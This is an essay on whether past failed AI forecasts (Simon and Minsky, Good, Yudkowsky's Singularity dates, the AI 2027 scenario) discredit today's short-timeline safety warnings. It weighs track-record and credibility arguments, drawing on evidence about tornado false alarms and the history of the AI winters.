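# Failed AI predictions as precedents in the debate over short-timeline safety warnings

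## How failed predictions are used against short-timeline warnings

Researchers have predicted since the 1950s that machines would soon match human intelligence, and many of the dates they gave have passed. Critics now cite those failed predictions against people who warn that very powerful AI may be only years away and that nobody yet knows how to control it. Three precedents come up repeatedly. In the 1960s Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, two founders of AI research, expected human-level machines within a generation, and their field later went through funding slumps that researchers call AI winters. Around 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a leading writer on AI risk, put early dates on the Singularity, the supposed point at which smarter-than-human intelligence makes change too fast for people to foresee. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, citing possible misuse,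 and no disaster followed.

Boys Who Cried AI's *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions*, an anonymous website from 2026, uses two of these precedents in this way. It lists 34 forecasts by date, with Simon, Minsky and Yudkowsky in the same column as *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In that scenario, AI automates AI research in early 2027, and superintelligence (AI far beyond any human) follows by the end of the year. The origin of one quotation, from Minsky in 1970, is disputed. More oddly, the archive labels 14 of the 34 "incorrect" predictions "Open", including *AI 2027*, because their dates have not yet come. It uses the old failures to present new forecasts as wrong before they can be tested.

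AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work, though some definitions are stricter than others. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the group behind *AI 2027*, uses a strict one, a system that equals the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, mostly avoids the term because experts mean such different things by it. "Short timelines" is the view that AGI or something stronger is likely within a few years, at most about ten. Toner recalls that before ChatGPT the phrase was looser and covered people who saw a real chance of extremely advanced AI in ten or twenty years. One 2016 post used 8,500 words to defend putting that chance above 10% by 2036.

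Forecasts in late 2026 lie decades apart. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has put AGI at around 2030, give or take a year. In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. Outside panels give much later dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting world events) polled in spring 2026 gave a median year of 2047 for AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century. The median expert said 2050. Some of the gap comes from definitions, because that milestone is broad, but some reflects disagreement about how fast AI will progress once it can do competent software work. The median superforecaster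 expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks, with 80% success, by 2028, almost two decades before the broader milestone, whereas Hassabis seems to expect a gap of a couple of years.

### Two arguments that travel together

The phrase "crying wolf" covers two inferences. One concerns whether the forecasts are true, and it is the track-record argument:

1. Earlier researchers forecast human-level AI by dates that have now passed.
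2. Human-level AI did not arrive by those dates.
3. Today's forecasters resemble the earlier ones in the ways that matter, such as their methods, evidence and incentives.
4. Therefore today's short timelines are probably wrong.

The credibility argument concerns whether anybody will listen:

1. The public hears a warning as having a date, whatever caveats came with it.
2. The date passes and the harm does not come.
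3. People lose trust in whoever gave the warning, and in others who warn of the same thing.
4. Therefore they will respond less to a later warning, even a correct one.

Either argument can hold without the other. The credibility argument holds in Aesop's fable, where the villagers stop responding, but they are wrong about the wolf. Conversely, a town's residents might go down to the cellar every time a siren sounds, even though it is nearly always a false alarm and its record gives them good reason to doubt it.

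People who write about AI often move from treating failed predictions as evidence against new warnings to arguing that they damage the credibility of those who warn. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), an essay for the British campaign Pull the Plug, first lists alarms about jobs and loss of control that have not "come to pass", then adds that citizens no longer know what to believe. In 2023 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risk, made only the credibility argument, and he made it because he thought the danger was real.

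### What a run of misses can show

Suppose that every five years from 1960 to 2005, somebody predicted that AGI would arrive within twenty years. The last of these ten forecasts would have come due in 2025. Whether AGI arrives in 2030 or in 2100, an observer in 2026 counts ten misses out of ten, so the observer can't use that record to tell which of the two dates is right. If AGI does arrive in 2030, the next forecast in the series, made in 2010, will be correct.

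Until a technology first arrives, every forecast of its arrival whose date has passed must be wrong. Additional failed forecasts of AGI therefore show only that AGI had not arrived, which everyone already knew.

The long wait for AGI is still some evidence against short timelines. If the yearly chance of arrival were constant but completely unknown, Laplace's rule of succession would give the probability of a further *m* years without AGI, after *n* years without it, as (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). The field was founded in 1956, 70 years ago, so the chance of ten more years without AGI is 71/81, or about 88%, which leaves about 12% for arrival within ten years. That is a reasonable starting point for a skeptic. But the estimate depends on how many years have passed, not on how many predictions failed, and it treats 2026 as no more promising a year than 1974. Anyone with evidence about recent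 progress should adjust it accordingly.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, Mueller (2026) compared current warnings of extinction with a century of failed predictions, including H. G. Wells's that the end of life was approaching and Hans Morgenthau's in 1979 that the world was moving toward nuclear war. These examples show that eminent people can be very sure and very wrong. They are weaker evidence of how often extinction forecasts fail, because nobody would survive to record a correct one.

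A run of failed predictions can be evidence of overconfidence, but the strength of that evidence depends on how sure the forecasters were. Suppose three forecasts cover 1965 to 1985, 1985 to 2005, and 2005 to 2025, so their windows do not overlap. If each forecaster gave even odds, and those odds were right given what people knew at the time, all three would fail one time in eight, so three failures would be only weak evidence of overconfidence. If each claimed 90% confidence, and that confidence was justified, all three would fail one time in a thousand, so the sensible conclusion is that the 90% was never justified. A reader should therefore heavily discount a new 90% forecast based on the same kind of reasoning, but should discount a 20% forecast much less.

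The argument then depends on whether today's forecasters reason in the same way. The Australian economist John Quiggin thinks the story has hardly changed. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, Quiggin (2026) reprinted his 2005 review of a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, which he said had previewed nearly all of the current claims, and compared superhuman AI to fusion power, always 20 years away. The comparison fits some of the history but fits the last decade badly, because the forecast arrival has moved closer instead of receding. Kokotajlo's own median date, which may be mistaken, moved from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022.

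The archive also leaves out people who expected too little progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What the leaders expected in six months tended to take between six and 18. Todd has argued for taking short timelines seriously since at least March 2025, and his evidence covers 18 months of progress, not the arrival of AGI. Still, he counted his own forecasts among those that were too slow, and the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that the field always errs toward hype.

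Skeptics' past claims can also be checked. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (2026), Gary Marcus endorsed the commentator Casey Mock's charge that the "doomer" community's predictions have been "nearly without exception, wrong". The essay also quotes a 2025 draft in which Marcus saw no evidence that language models could outcompete scientists and technologists except in menial work such as autocomplete for coding. By February 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code was earning revenue at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year. The historian Rutger Bregman makes the opposite argument in *Yes, you should panic about AI* (2026), claiming that for ten years those who warned about AI have been right and those who called it a con have been wrong. This is too generous to the people giving warnings, because Bregman picks the weakest skeptics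 and passes over dates that the other side had to move.

### The moving dates of *AI 2027*

*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a January 2026 post from the AI Futures Project, lists the successive medians of Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland. Each median is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will have arrived. The last row applies the shift of about 18 months that the group announced in April 2026.

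| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* appears) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Around the turn of 2026, several newspapers reported that the group had postponed its predicted date for the end of humanity. The group objected that journalists had treated 2027 as a confident prediction and had compared an old mode (the single most likely year) with newer medians. When a forecaster thinks AGI might come soon but could also take decades, the median falls later than the mode, so comparing the two makes the forecast seem to have slipped more than it did.

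The complaint is fair, but it doesn't settle the matter. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI did move back by more than two years in nine months, so the expected wait grew longer. *AI 2027* also has a year in its title, so it isn't very surprising that readers remember that year.

In April 2026 the group moved its dates earlier again, citing faster progress in coding agents. Kokotajlo now estimated that the length of software task AI can complete doubles every four months, rather than every 5.5. A later post, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), reported that events were running at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. It also reported some failed predictions. The Chinese government had apparently not consolidated the country's AI projects by mid-2026, although the scenario had predicted it would, and public attention to AI had not risen on the chosen survey measure. By November the group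 expected an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design ever better AI systems, to start in 2027, according to jefftk's *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (2026).

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* (2026) shows that other forecasters also moved toward earlier dates in 2023 and 2024, later dates in 2025, and earlier dates again from January to April 2026, when every forecaster who revised moved in that direction. Forecasters should revise their estimates on new evidence, but when a median forecast shifts across three years in little over a year, no single value of it deserves much weight in a warning or a rebuttal.

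Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the journalist Garrison Lovely for *MIT Technology Review* in December 2025 that the case for AI safety does not depend on imminence. If people learned that a large asteroid would hit the Earth decades from now, he said, they would not wait until the year before impact to start thinking about it. If Russell is right, the track-record argument could completely discredit short timelines without defeating the case for safety research. Marcus is scornful of near-term dates but agrees that the case for safety does not depend on them, and writes that even ten to twenty years is "not a lot". Timelines still affect what should be done first, including whether it is reasonable to demand a pause in development next year.

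### Do false alarms stop people listening?

The best measurements come from American tornado warnings, about three quarters of which are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter used a regression on casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 to compare parts of the United States with higher and lower shares of false alarms. Where the share was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12 to 29% more people and injured 14 to 32% more, other things equal. This evidence is indirect, because Simmons and Sutter observed deaths and injuries and inferred that people had ignored the warnings.

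Surveys of behavior are less consistent. Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action, even though their perceptions of the false-alarm rate did not correlate with the actual rate. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, ran four surveys with 4,162 residents of the southeastern states. A county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether people took shelter, and respondents who believed that false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter.

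Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn's experiment in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015) isolates the mechanism better. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Very high false-alarm rates led to worse decisions, but slightly reducing the rate made no significant difference. Adding a probability to the forecast improved both compliance with the advice and decision quality.

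So false alarms probably do make people respond less to warnings, but they don't seem to make people ignore warnings entirely, as the villagers did. It is doubtful how far this effect carries over to AI. A tornado warning expires within the hour, comes from one official source, and requires little of a household. Residents may live through dozens of them. Warnings about AI come from many people who disagree with each other, take years to expire, and call for expensive action by governments. People can also see the technology change between warnings, whereas a household learns nothing about the next storm from a quiet evening. The finding about probabilities seems most likely to apply to AI, since it concerns how people read forecasts on any subject.

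In 2023, Ó hÉigeartaigh worried more about leaders than households. He thought dangerous AI was most likely over ten years off, and pictured a 2028 in which there had been no catastrophe, politicians were embarrassed at having spoken up, and the period of real danger was only beginning. He advised people to say openly that they did not know when dangerous AI would arrive and that it might well be more than a decade away. One reader replied that AI would be so impressive by 2028 that few would think the warnings foolish. Ó hÉigeartaigh agreed that this was a strong objection and plausible, even likely. Another reader, however, expected people who enjoyed useful and apparently harmless systems to become less willing to believe in the risk.

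In December 2024 Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, told a panel at the newspaper's DealBook Summit that people had begun to discount the warnings because AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world". A defender of the safety movement answered him the next month, after asking on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had since proved false. None of the replies contained one. Many of the supposed false alarms were calls for regulation as a precaution, and a person can want a model audited without predicting that it will kill anyone. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whom critics often accuse of false alarms, said in 2023 that smarter-than-human AI was five to 20 years away, so his prediction could still come true as late as 2043.

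The search was weak, as its author admitted, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many of them were sympathetic. The author also conceded that some proposals had set their thresholds too low, including one set below the level of models that companies had already released. If AI capable of disempowering humanity has not emerged within ten years at the most, the author wrote, it will be fair to say that the movement cried wolf. That is an unusually clear commitment, which critics can check in 2035.

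So far the public has kept paying attention to short-timeline warnings. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, agreed and put the chance above 10% within ten years; his post drew 37 million views. Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an essay hostile to the claims, found it strange that they had such an impact when people had been making them for years. That impact would be surprising if repeated warnings made people stop listening. But much of the attention was scornful, so it doesn't show that people trusted the warnings.

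Marcus's charge is almost the reverse of the credibility argument. He objects to near-term forecasts because powerful people believed them. By announcing that AGI was close, he argues, the doomers gave AI companies free publicity and persuaded the White House that language models were vital to the nation. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus 2026), written after Coxon's resignation, repeats the charge that investors put in billions more with each new alarm. Marcus also fears a boy-who-cried-wolf problem when real AGI arrives. Both could be true, of different audiences or at different times, but evidence that the forecasts moved investors and officials counts against the idea that those same people had stopped listening. The causal claim is also hard to check, because Anthropic's annualized revenue had been growing tenfold a year, which would interest investors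 even if they had never heard the forecasts.

### Four questions for each precedent

Simon and Minsky, Yudkowsky, and OpenAI made different kinds of statements, and listing them all as failed predictions hides the differences. Four questions help to identify those differences.

1. What exactly was the claim? The quarrel over *AI 2027* came largely from readers who took a likeliest year for a confident date. An old quotation needs the same care about its milestone, its deadline and its stated confidence, and about whether the person said it at all.
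2. Was it a promise, a forecast or a precaution? A scientist who promises progress may be asking for money, and a forecaster states what is likely. Somebody who takes a precaution says only that harm is possible, and the absence of harm does not refute that.
3. How wrong was it? Company leaders whose six months turned into 18 made a different order of mistake from a researcher whose twenty years have become sixty.
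4. Who paid for the error? It may have been the forecaster's reputation, or the budgets of colleagues who had promised nothing, or users who waited for a tool they could safely have had. An overconfident forecast that costs only its author is a poor guide to what happens when a whole field has staked its funding on one.

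## Simon, Minsky and the AI winters

On November 14, 1957, Herbert Simon told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing, and a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. He predicted that by then computers would also write music that critics found to have considerable aesthetic value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements about them. Simon had prepared the address with Allen Newell, another AI pioneer, and a journal published it as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Extracts reprinted on the economics blog Conversable Economist include a much broader claim, that machines would come to handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Simon gave no date for this beyond "a visible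 future".

In a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage corporations, Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". A 1965 book reprinted the essay, so the prediction is often dated to 1965, which puts its deadline at 1985 instead of 1980. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who checked the original sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, thinks people exaggerate what Simon meant. In the sentence after the prediction, Simon says that people will keep a comparative advantage in jobs that need flexible handling of rough surroundings, in some kinds of problem solving, and in face-to-face service. Comparative advantage means being relatively better at something, so people can have it even in work that machines do better. If a machine is ten times as good as a person at bookkeeping but only twice as good at digging, more gets done when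 the machine keeps the books and the person digs.

Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have been talking about human-level AI at all. That seems too generous. People can have a comparative advantage even over a machine that outperforms them at everything, so the passage qualifies Simon's prediction about jobs but not his prediction about capability. The historian Thomas Haigh, in his 2023 Communications of the ACM column *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, quotes an even stronger prediction from 1960, in which Simon said the technical ability to replace "any and all human functions in organizations" was "much less than 25 years" away. Simon's forecast about jobs has proved more accurate. In *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, Langlois (2002) judged that his picture of how people and machines would divide up work was remarkably accurate.

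Marvin Minsky was vaguer about dates. In 1961, aged 33, he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime; he died in 2016. In a 1967 book he wrote more confidently that "the problem of creating ‘artificial intelligence’ will be substantially solved" within a generation.

Among early forecasters, the one most like today's forecasters is I. J. Good, a British mathematician. He expected a machine that would design better machines and set off an "explosion" in technology. In 1959 he estimated that this would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", if it happened within a century. In 1962 he guessed 1978. By 1970, eight years later, he had pushed the date back 16 years, to about 1994, give or take ten years.

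Taking Minsky's generation as 30 years, the record looks like this:

| Forecast | Made | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer beats the chess champion (Simon and Newell) | 1957 | 1967 | 1997, about 30 years late |
| Computer proves an important new theorem (Simon and Newell) | 1957 | 1967 | By November 2026, at most 59 years late |
| Machines can do any human work (Simon) | 1960 | 1980 | Not yet, at least 46 years late |
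| AI "substantially solved" (Minsky) | 1967 | about 1997 | Still in dispute, about 29 years late so far |
| Intelligence explosion (Good) | 1962 | 1978 | Not yet, at least 48 years late |

Chess took almost 40 years instead of ten, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. How late the theorem was depends on what counts as important. A lenient standard might put it in 1996, when an automated prover settled the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra from the 1930s. The Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859, is clearly important, and its proof came, with AI, in November 2026. By that standard, the theorem took about seven times as long as Simon and Newell predicted. They predicted the right kind of achievement in both cases, but that was little help to anyone who planned around the dates.

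One famous forecast attributed to Minsky doesn't belong in the table because he may never have made it. In November 1970 *Life* magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach that quoted Minsky as expecting, in three to eight years, a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, able to read Shakespeare and grease a car. Minsky denied having said this as soon as he saw it in print, wrote a long rebuttal, and in an interview published in 1997 still called the quotation "made up". Darrach was careless elsewhere, misspelling the name of the robot he was writing about, Shakey, and calling Alan Turing "Ronald". He also wrote that Shakey could roam the moon for months without instructions from Earth, when according to the historian Daniel Crevier it could barely get down a straight corridor.

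Minsky's memory isn't conclusive either. He recalled sharing John McCarthy's view that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years, but the earliest evidence Muehlhauser could find that he held it dates from 1981. Critics can leave out the quotation and cite the 1967 book, which is in Minsky's own words.

### What other researchers expected

The Edinburgh AI researcher Donald Michie published the results of a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence, though it isn't clear whether he ran the poll. Of those who answered, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. Asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs, about half called it negligible and most of the rest called it substantial, according to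 *Michie Survey*, a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts.

So at least seven in ten respondents thought human-level AI was more than 20 years away. In a collection of public forecasts that AI Impacts studied, all six from before 1980 were shorter than the collection's median of 30 years. The gap suggests that the quotable founders were more optimistic than their colleagues. But the poll apparently offered no choice between 20 and 50 years, and it didn't record how confident respondents were. The field had also had some disappointments by 1972, so the poll doesn't show what the same people would have said in 1960.

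Some eminent people were doubtful even then. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had attended the 1956 conference that launched AI. In 1963 he judged that the problem of what to do about machines smarter than people was "a long way in the future" and that people might never have to face it. At a 1961 panel, Minsky offered to bet that a computer of the day could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce of Bell Labs, who said he was no expert on computers, asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long. Most early AI papers gave no timeline. Muehlhauser suspects that skeptics had less reason to publish one, which would bias the record toward optimists.

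### Did the forecasts cause the winters?

Machine translation lost its US government funding first, after a committee sponsored by the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA reported in 1966 that no machine had translated general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs of what simple neural networks could not do, and according to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, funding for neural network research soon dwindled to almost nothing.

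In Britain, the Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, to review AI. Haigh says the council wanted grounds for withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. Lighthill's report, published in 1973, supported industrial automation and the computer modeling of brains but opposed attempts to unite them in a general science of machine intelligence. The government ended support for AI research at all but two universities. In the same year, the US Congress barred ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, from funding work with no direct military purpose, because it was worried during the Vietnam era about military influence on universities. ARPA, later DARPA, had been the main funder of AI at MIT and Stanford.

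Historians disagree about how to interpret this. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, describes a loss of trust in which the founders won ARPA's money with promises, failed to deliver, and lost the credibility to make more. His strongest evidence comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who remembered researchers "caught up in a web of increasing exaggeration". Having promised too much in one proposal, they felt they couldn't promise less in the next. Moravec said ARPA felt duped and cut contracts worth two million dollars a year to almost nothing.

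Haigh doubts that there was an AI winter in the 1970s. Membership of the main American special interest group for AI rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, supposedly the worst years. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson, in his history of the field, dates the "boomtimes" from about 1975. These accounts can be reconciled with those of a winter, because interest in AI could grow while contract funding shrank, and most of the people who later wrote the memoirs came from the few laboratories that depended on ARPA contracts.

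Most of the cuts came before the deadlines in the forecasts of human-level AI, which counts against the idea that missed forecasts caused them. The translation report appeared a year before Simon and Newell's ten years were up. Lighthill's report and the new limits on ARPA came seven years before Simon's deadline for machines that could do any work, and more than two decades before the generation Minsky had allowed was over. Lighthill's report is the best case for a link because he attacked the general ambition, but it also has a local explanation in the Council's quarrel with one laboratory. Moravec's complaint is about proposals that promised a funder results within a few years. Overpromising of that kind probably did cost the top laboratories money, but there is little evidence that the grand forecasts did.

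The evidence that failed predictions of human-level AI led to an AI winter is even weaker for the second winter. The boom of the early 1980s was in expert systems, programs that applied hundreds or thousands of rules collected from human specialists. One of them, which configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation, saved the company an estimated $40 million a year. By 1988 the AI industry had grown from a few million dollars to billions. Companies were buying narrow tools, and hardly anybody was forecasting anything broader. The collection of published forecasts that Muehlhauser examined has only three individual predictions of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, all extrapolated from computer power and none closely tied to expert systems.

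Older researchers could see trouble coming. At a 1984 conference panel, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case that he said some people called the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists were then debating. In it, within five years, the Pentagon's autonomous vehicles would fail, Japan would drop its national computing project, AI startups would go out of business, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects to keep their funding. He thought this unlikely but urged the field to discipline itself to prevent it.

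At the end of 1987 DARPA abandoned its autonomous land vehicle. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a second column by Haigh in Communications of the ACM, explains that customers found that software meant to replace experts needed new experts to maintain it. By 1989 Digital had 59 technical staff maintaining its systems, and few other companies could afford that. Relational databases reached the market at about the same time, also with bold claims, but they thrived because customers could use them. Research on neural networks continued under names such as machine learning.

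The 1980s also produced a false alarm about Japan. Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's and the leading promoter of expert systems, warned in a 1983 book with Pamela McCorduck that Japan's project could make it the world's dominant industrial power. The United States responded with a billion-dollar military program, and Japan never came to dominate computing. Garvey thinks Feigenbaum turned to threats because promises had stopped working, and Gary Marcus says something similar about today's doomers and their investors. DARPA's distrust of AI lasted only roughly a decade. The agency had felt duped in the early 1970s but was funding AI on a large scale again by 1983.

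### Are experts any good at this?

Critics usually take overconfidence to be the lesson of the period. Conversable Economist wrote in 2020 that Simon and Newell's mistake doesn't prove that today's optimism is unfounded, but that the most expert and imaginative people may be so excited by progress that they understate what is left to do. A second lesson is that research funding also suffers when commercial booms collapse, as Senator points out in *Implications for AI Research*, which compares the expert systems boom with the current one in language models.

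The statistical case for overconfidence comes largely from Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), which reduced 95 dated predictions of human-level AI to a single year each. The expert predictions were often 50 years apart. About a third of them placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Non-experts' predictions showed much the same pattern, as did 15 predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts added nothing, and that recent predictions probably suffered from the same errors as the old ones.

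Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that their spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. They had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority rather than on a model or an argument, so Ray Kurzweil, Good and Moravec were in both groups. Both authors accepted the correction. When Armstrong sorted the data again, 54% of predictions by researchers specializing in AGI put it 10 to 25 years away, against 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. The groups did differ, and the people closest to AGI were the most optimistic. That could be because they know more, or because people who think AGI is near are more likely to work on it.

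AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains a different flaw in the comparison with failed predictions. Suppose that in every decade people split their forecasts evenly between ten, twenty and thirty years. The forecasts that have failed so far will skew short, because many of the long ones haven't reached their dates. If the failed forecasts nevertheless have the same mix of lengths as the whole set, the recent forecasts must differ from the early ones.

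Muehlhauser doubts that the sample can support much. After AI Impacts removed duplicates and other errors, 65 predictions remained. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of 1990s futurists, and 23 from one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. Contractors working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which one of those futurists co-founded, assembled the original list. A search through other networks might have found quite different forecasts. For the 1960s, the statistics therefore add little to the handful of well-known quotations.

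The argument about feedback still holds. People become good forecasters when they quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody forecasting the first AGI has had that chance. Armstrong and Sotala also separated progress that comes from steady work, which project managers can estimate fairly well, from progress that needs a new idea, which can come earlier or later than expected. Their example of the second kind was the Riemann hypothesis. They remarked that its age suggested it probably wasn't about to be settled, and it was settled 14 years later.

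### Promises, warnings and Dreyfus

People who defend today's warnings can point out that the motives differ. Simon and Minsky were AI builders promising success, whereas today's warnings are meant to slow the builders down or make them careful.

But Simon and Newell didn't describe themselves that way. When the mathematician Richard Bellman objected to their predictions, Simon and Newell (1958), *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, summarized his charges as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist" and answered them one by one. As Garvey quotes the reply, they wanted intellectual leaders to start thinking about advances that they judged to be "only a decade off". Someone warning about AGI in 2026 could say the same. Others also took the forecasts as a warning. Fear that automation would destroy jobs grew in the early 1960s, and in 1964 President Johnson set up a national commission on it.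 Garvey writes that the fear was fading by the late 1960s, as it became clear that the machines weren't coming. This episode is a better precedent for the credibility argument than either winter, although the warning was about jobs, not machines escaping control.

Of the period's skeptics, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus looks best in hindsight. His 1965 report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* reviewed game playing, translation, problem solving and pattern recognition, and found that work in each had succeeded quickly on simple cases and then stagnated. He argued that people notice what matters in a situation, tolerate ambiguity, and keep a great deal in the background of their attention, rather than working through long lists of possibilities by rule. The programs of the time had no equivalent abilities. AI researchers hardly responded, and often misrepresented him when they did. Muehlhauser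 expected to side with the researchers, but after reading the report he concluded that Dreyfus had been largely correct about 1960s methods, and for roughly the right reasons.

Skeptics made mistakes too. Mortimer Taube, a librarian, argued against AI in 1961 using Gödel's incompleteness theorem, according to which any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains truths it cannot prove. He never explained why the theorem would limit machines but not brains. Dreyfus often wrote that a "digital computer" could not do something when his argument applied only to computers programmed with explicit symbols and rules.

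That limit matters now because today's leading systems are neural networks that learn from data. Shannon suggested in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might need a machine in which no single component had a simple, describable job, and he thought such a machine might be very hard to invent. His description fits modern networks quite well. A critic who wants to do for these systems what Dreyfus did for the older ones can't rely on Simon's missed dates, and has to find the tasks on which today's systems stall and explain why.

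## Yudkowsky's early dates for the Singularity

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and later became the best-known person warning that AI could kill everyone. Critics cite his early dates for the Singularity because he, unlike Simon and Minsky, is among those giving today's warnings.

Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, a hostile response to Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, reports that he declared in 1996 that the Singularity would come in 2021, soon changed the date to 2025, and also predicted that nanotechnology would kill everyone by 2010. The list of predictions in the surviving texts is longer and less tidy.

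| When | Age and role | Statement | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1996 | 17, posting essays online | Singularity in 2021 | Forecast, by later accounts |
| Early 1999 | 19, planning his own AI project | Self-improving AI in 2020, nanotechnological war before 2015 | Forecast |
| January 2000 | 20, proposing an institute | Singularity by 2010, preferably 2005 | Target |
| October 2000 | 21, at the new Singularity Institute | 2005 to 2020, probably 2008 or 2010 | Forecast |
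| May 2001 | 21, research fellow there | 2005 with enough money; the institute to finish around 2008 | Target |
| October 2001 | 22, research fellow there | 90% likely between 2005 and 2020 | Forecast |

The 1996 date is the hardest to check. Yudkowsky gave no year in his e-mail announcing *Staring into the Singularity*, only an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible. A reader commenting on *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications* could not find a copy of the essay from before 2000. A subscriber to a futurist mailing list recalled in January 2001 that the first date had been 2035.

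### Targets, forecasts and one real warning

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) set 2010 as the target date for the Singularity, with 2005 preferable, but added that this was "not the most likely date". It was his guess at the deadline for beating more destructive technologies. In a 2001 version of *Staring into the Singularity*, he wrote that he did not "project" the Singularity but had a "target date" of 2005. He thought he had a reasonable chance of meeting it if someone gave him a hundred million dollars a year. Nobody did, so 2005 isn't a failed forecast. He still greatly overestimated what he could do with the money, since AI companies have spent far more than that every year without producing a Singularity.

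In October 2000 the institute's website gave a "best guess" of 2005 to 2020 for the Singularity, probably around 2008 or 2010, with the caveat that this was "only a guess" and depended heavily on funding. Boys Who Cried AI lists the prediction under 2001 in different words, omits the caveat, and records the predicted year as 2010. The entry is careless, but correcting it would hardly change the result, because 2020 has also passed without a Singularity.

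Yudkowsky hedged less in an October 2001 e-mail, *Re: Posthuman Politics*. He wrote that 2005 to 2020 covered "nine-tenths of the probability spectrum", or 2005 to 2025 if nobody organized a drive for the Singularity, and that projecting a Singularity in 2050 was "absurd" unless something like a nuclear war intervened. He added, "If I'm wrong, I'm wrong." One missed 90% range proves little by itself, but dismissing 2050 was worse, because a quarter of a century later, with far more evidence, superforecasters still give a median of 2047 for a milestone that falls short of a Singularity.

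Yudkowsky later explained that he had arrived at 2005 to 2020 by starting with his real guess, 2008 to 2015, and moving both ends outward until a date outside the range seemed unlikely. This method is flawed because the range depends on the first guess, and people tend to adjust too little from it.

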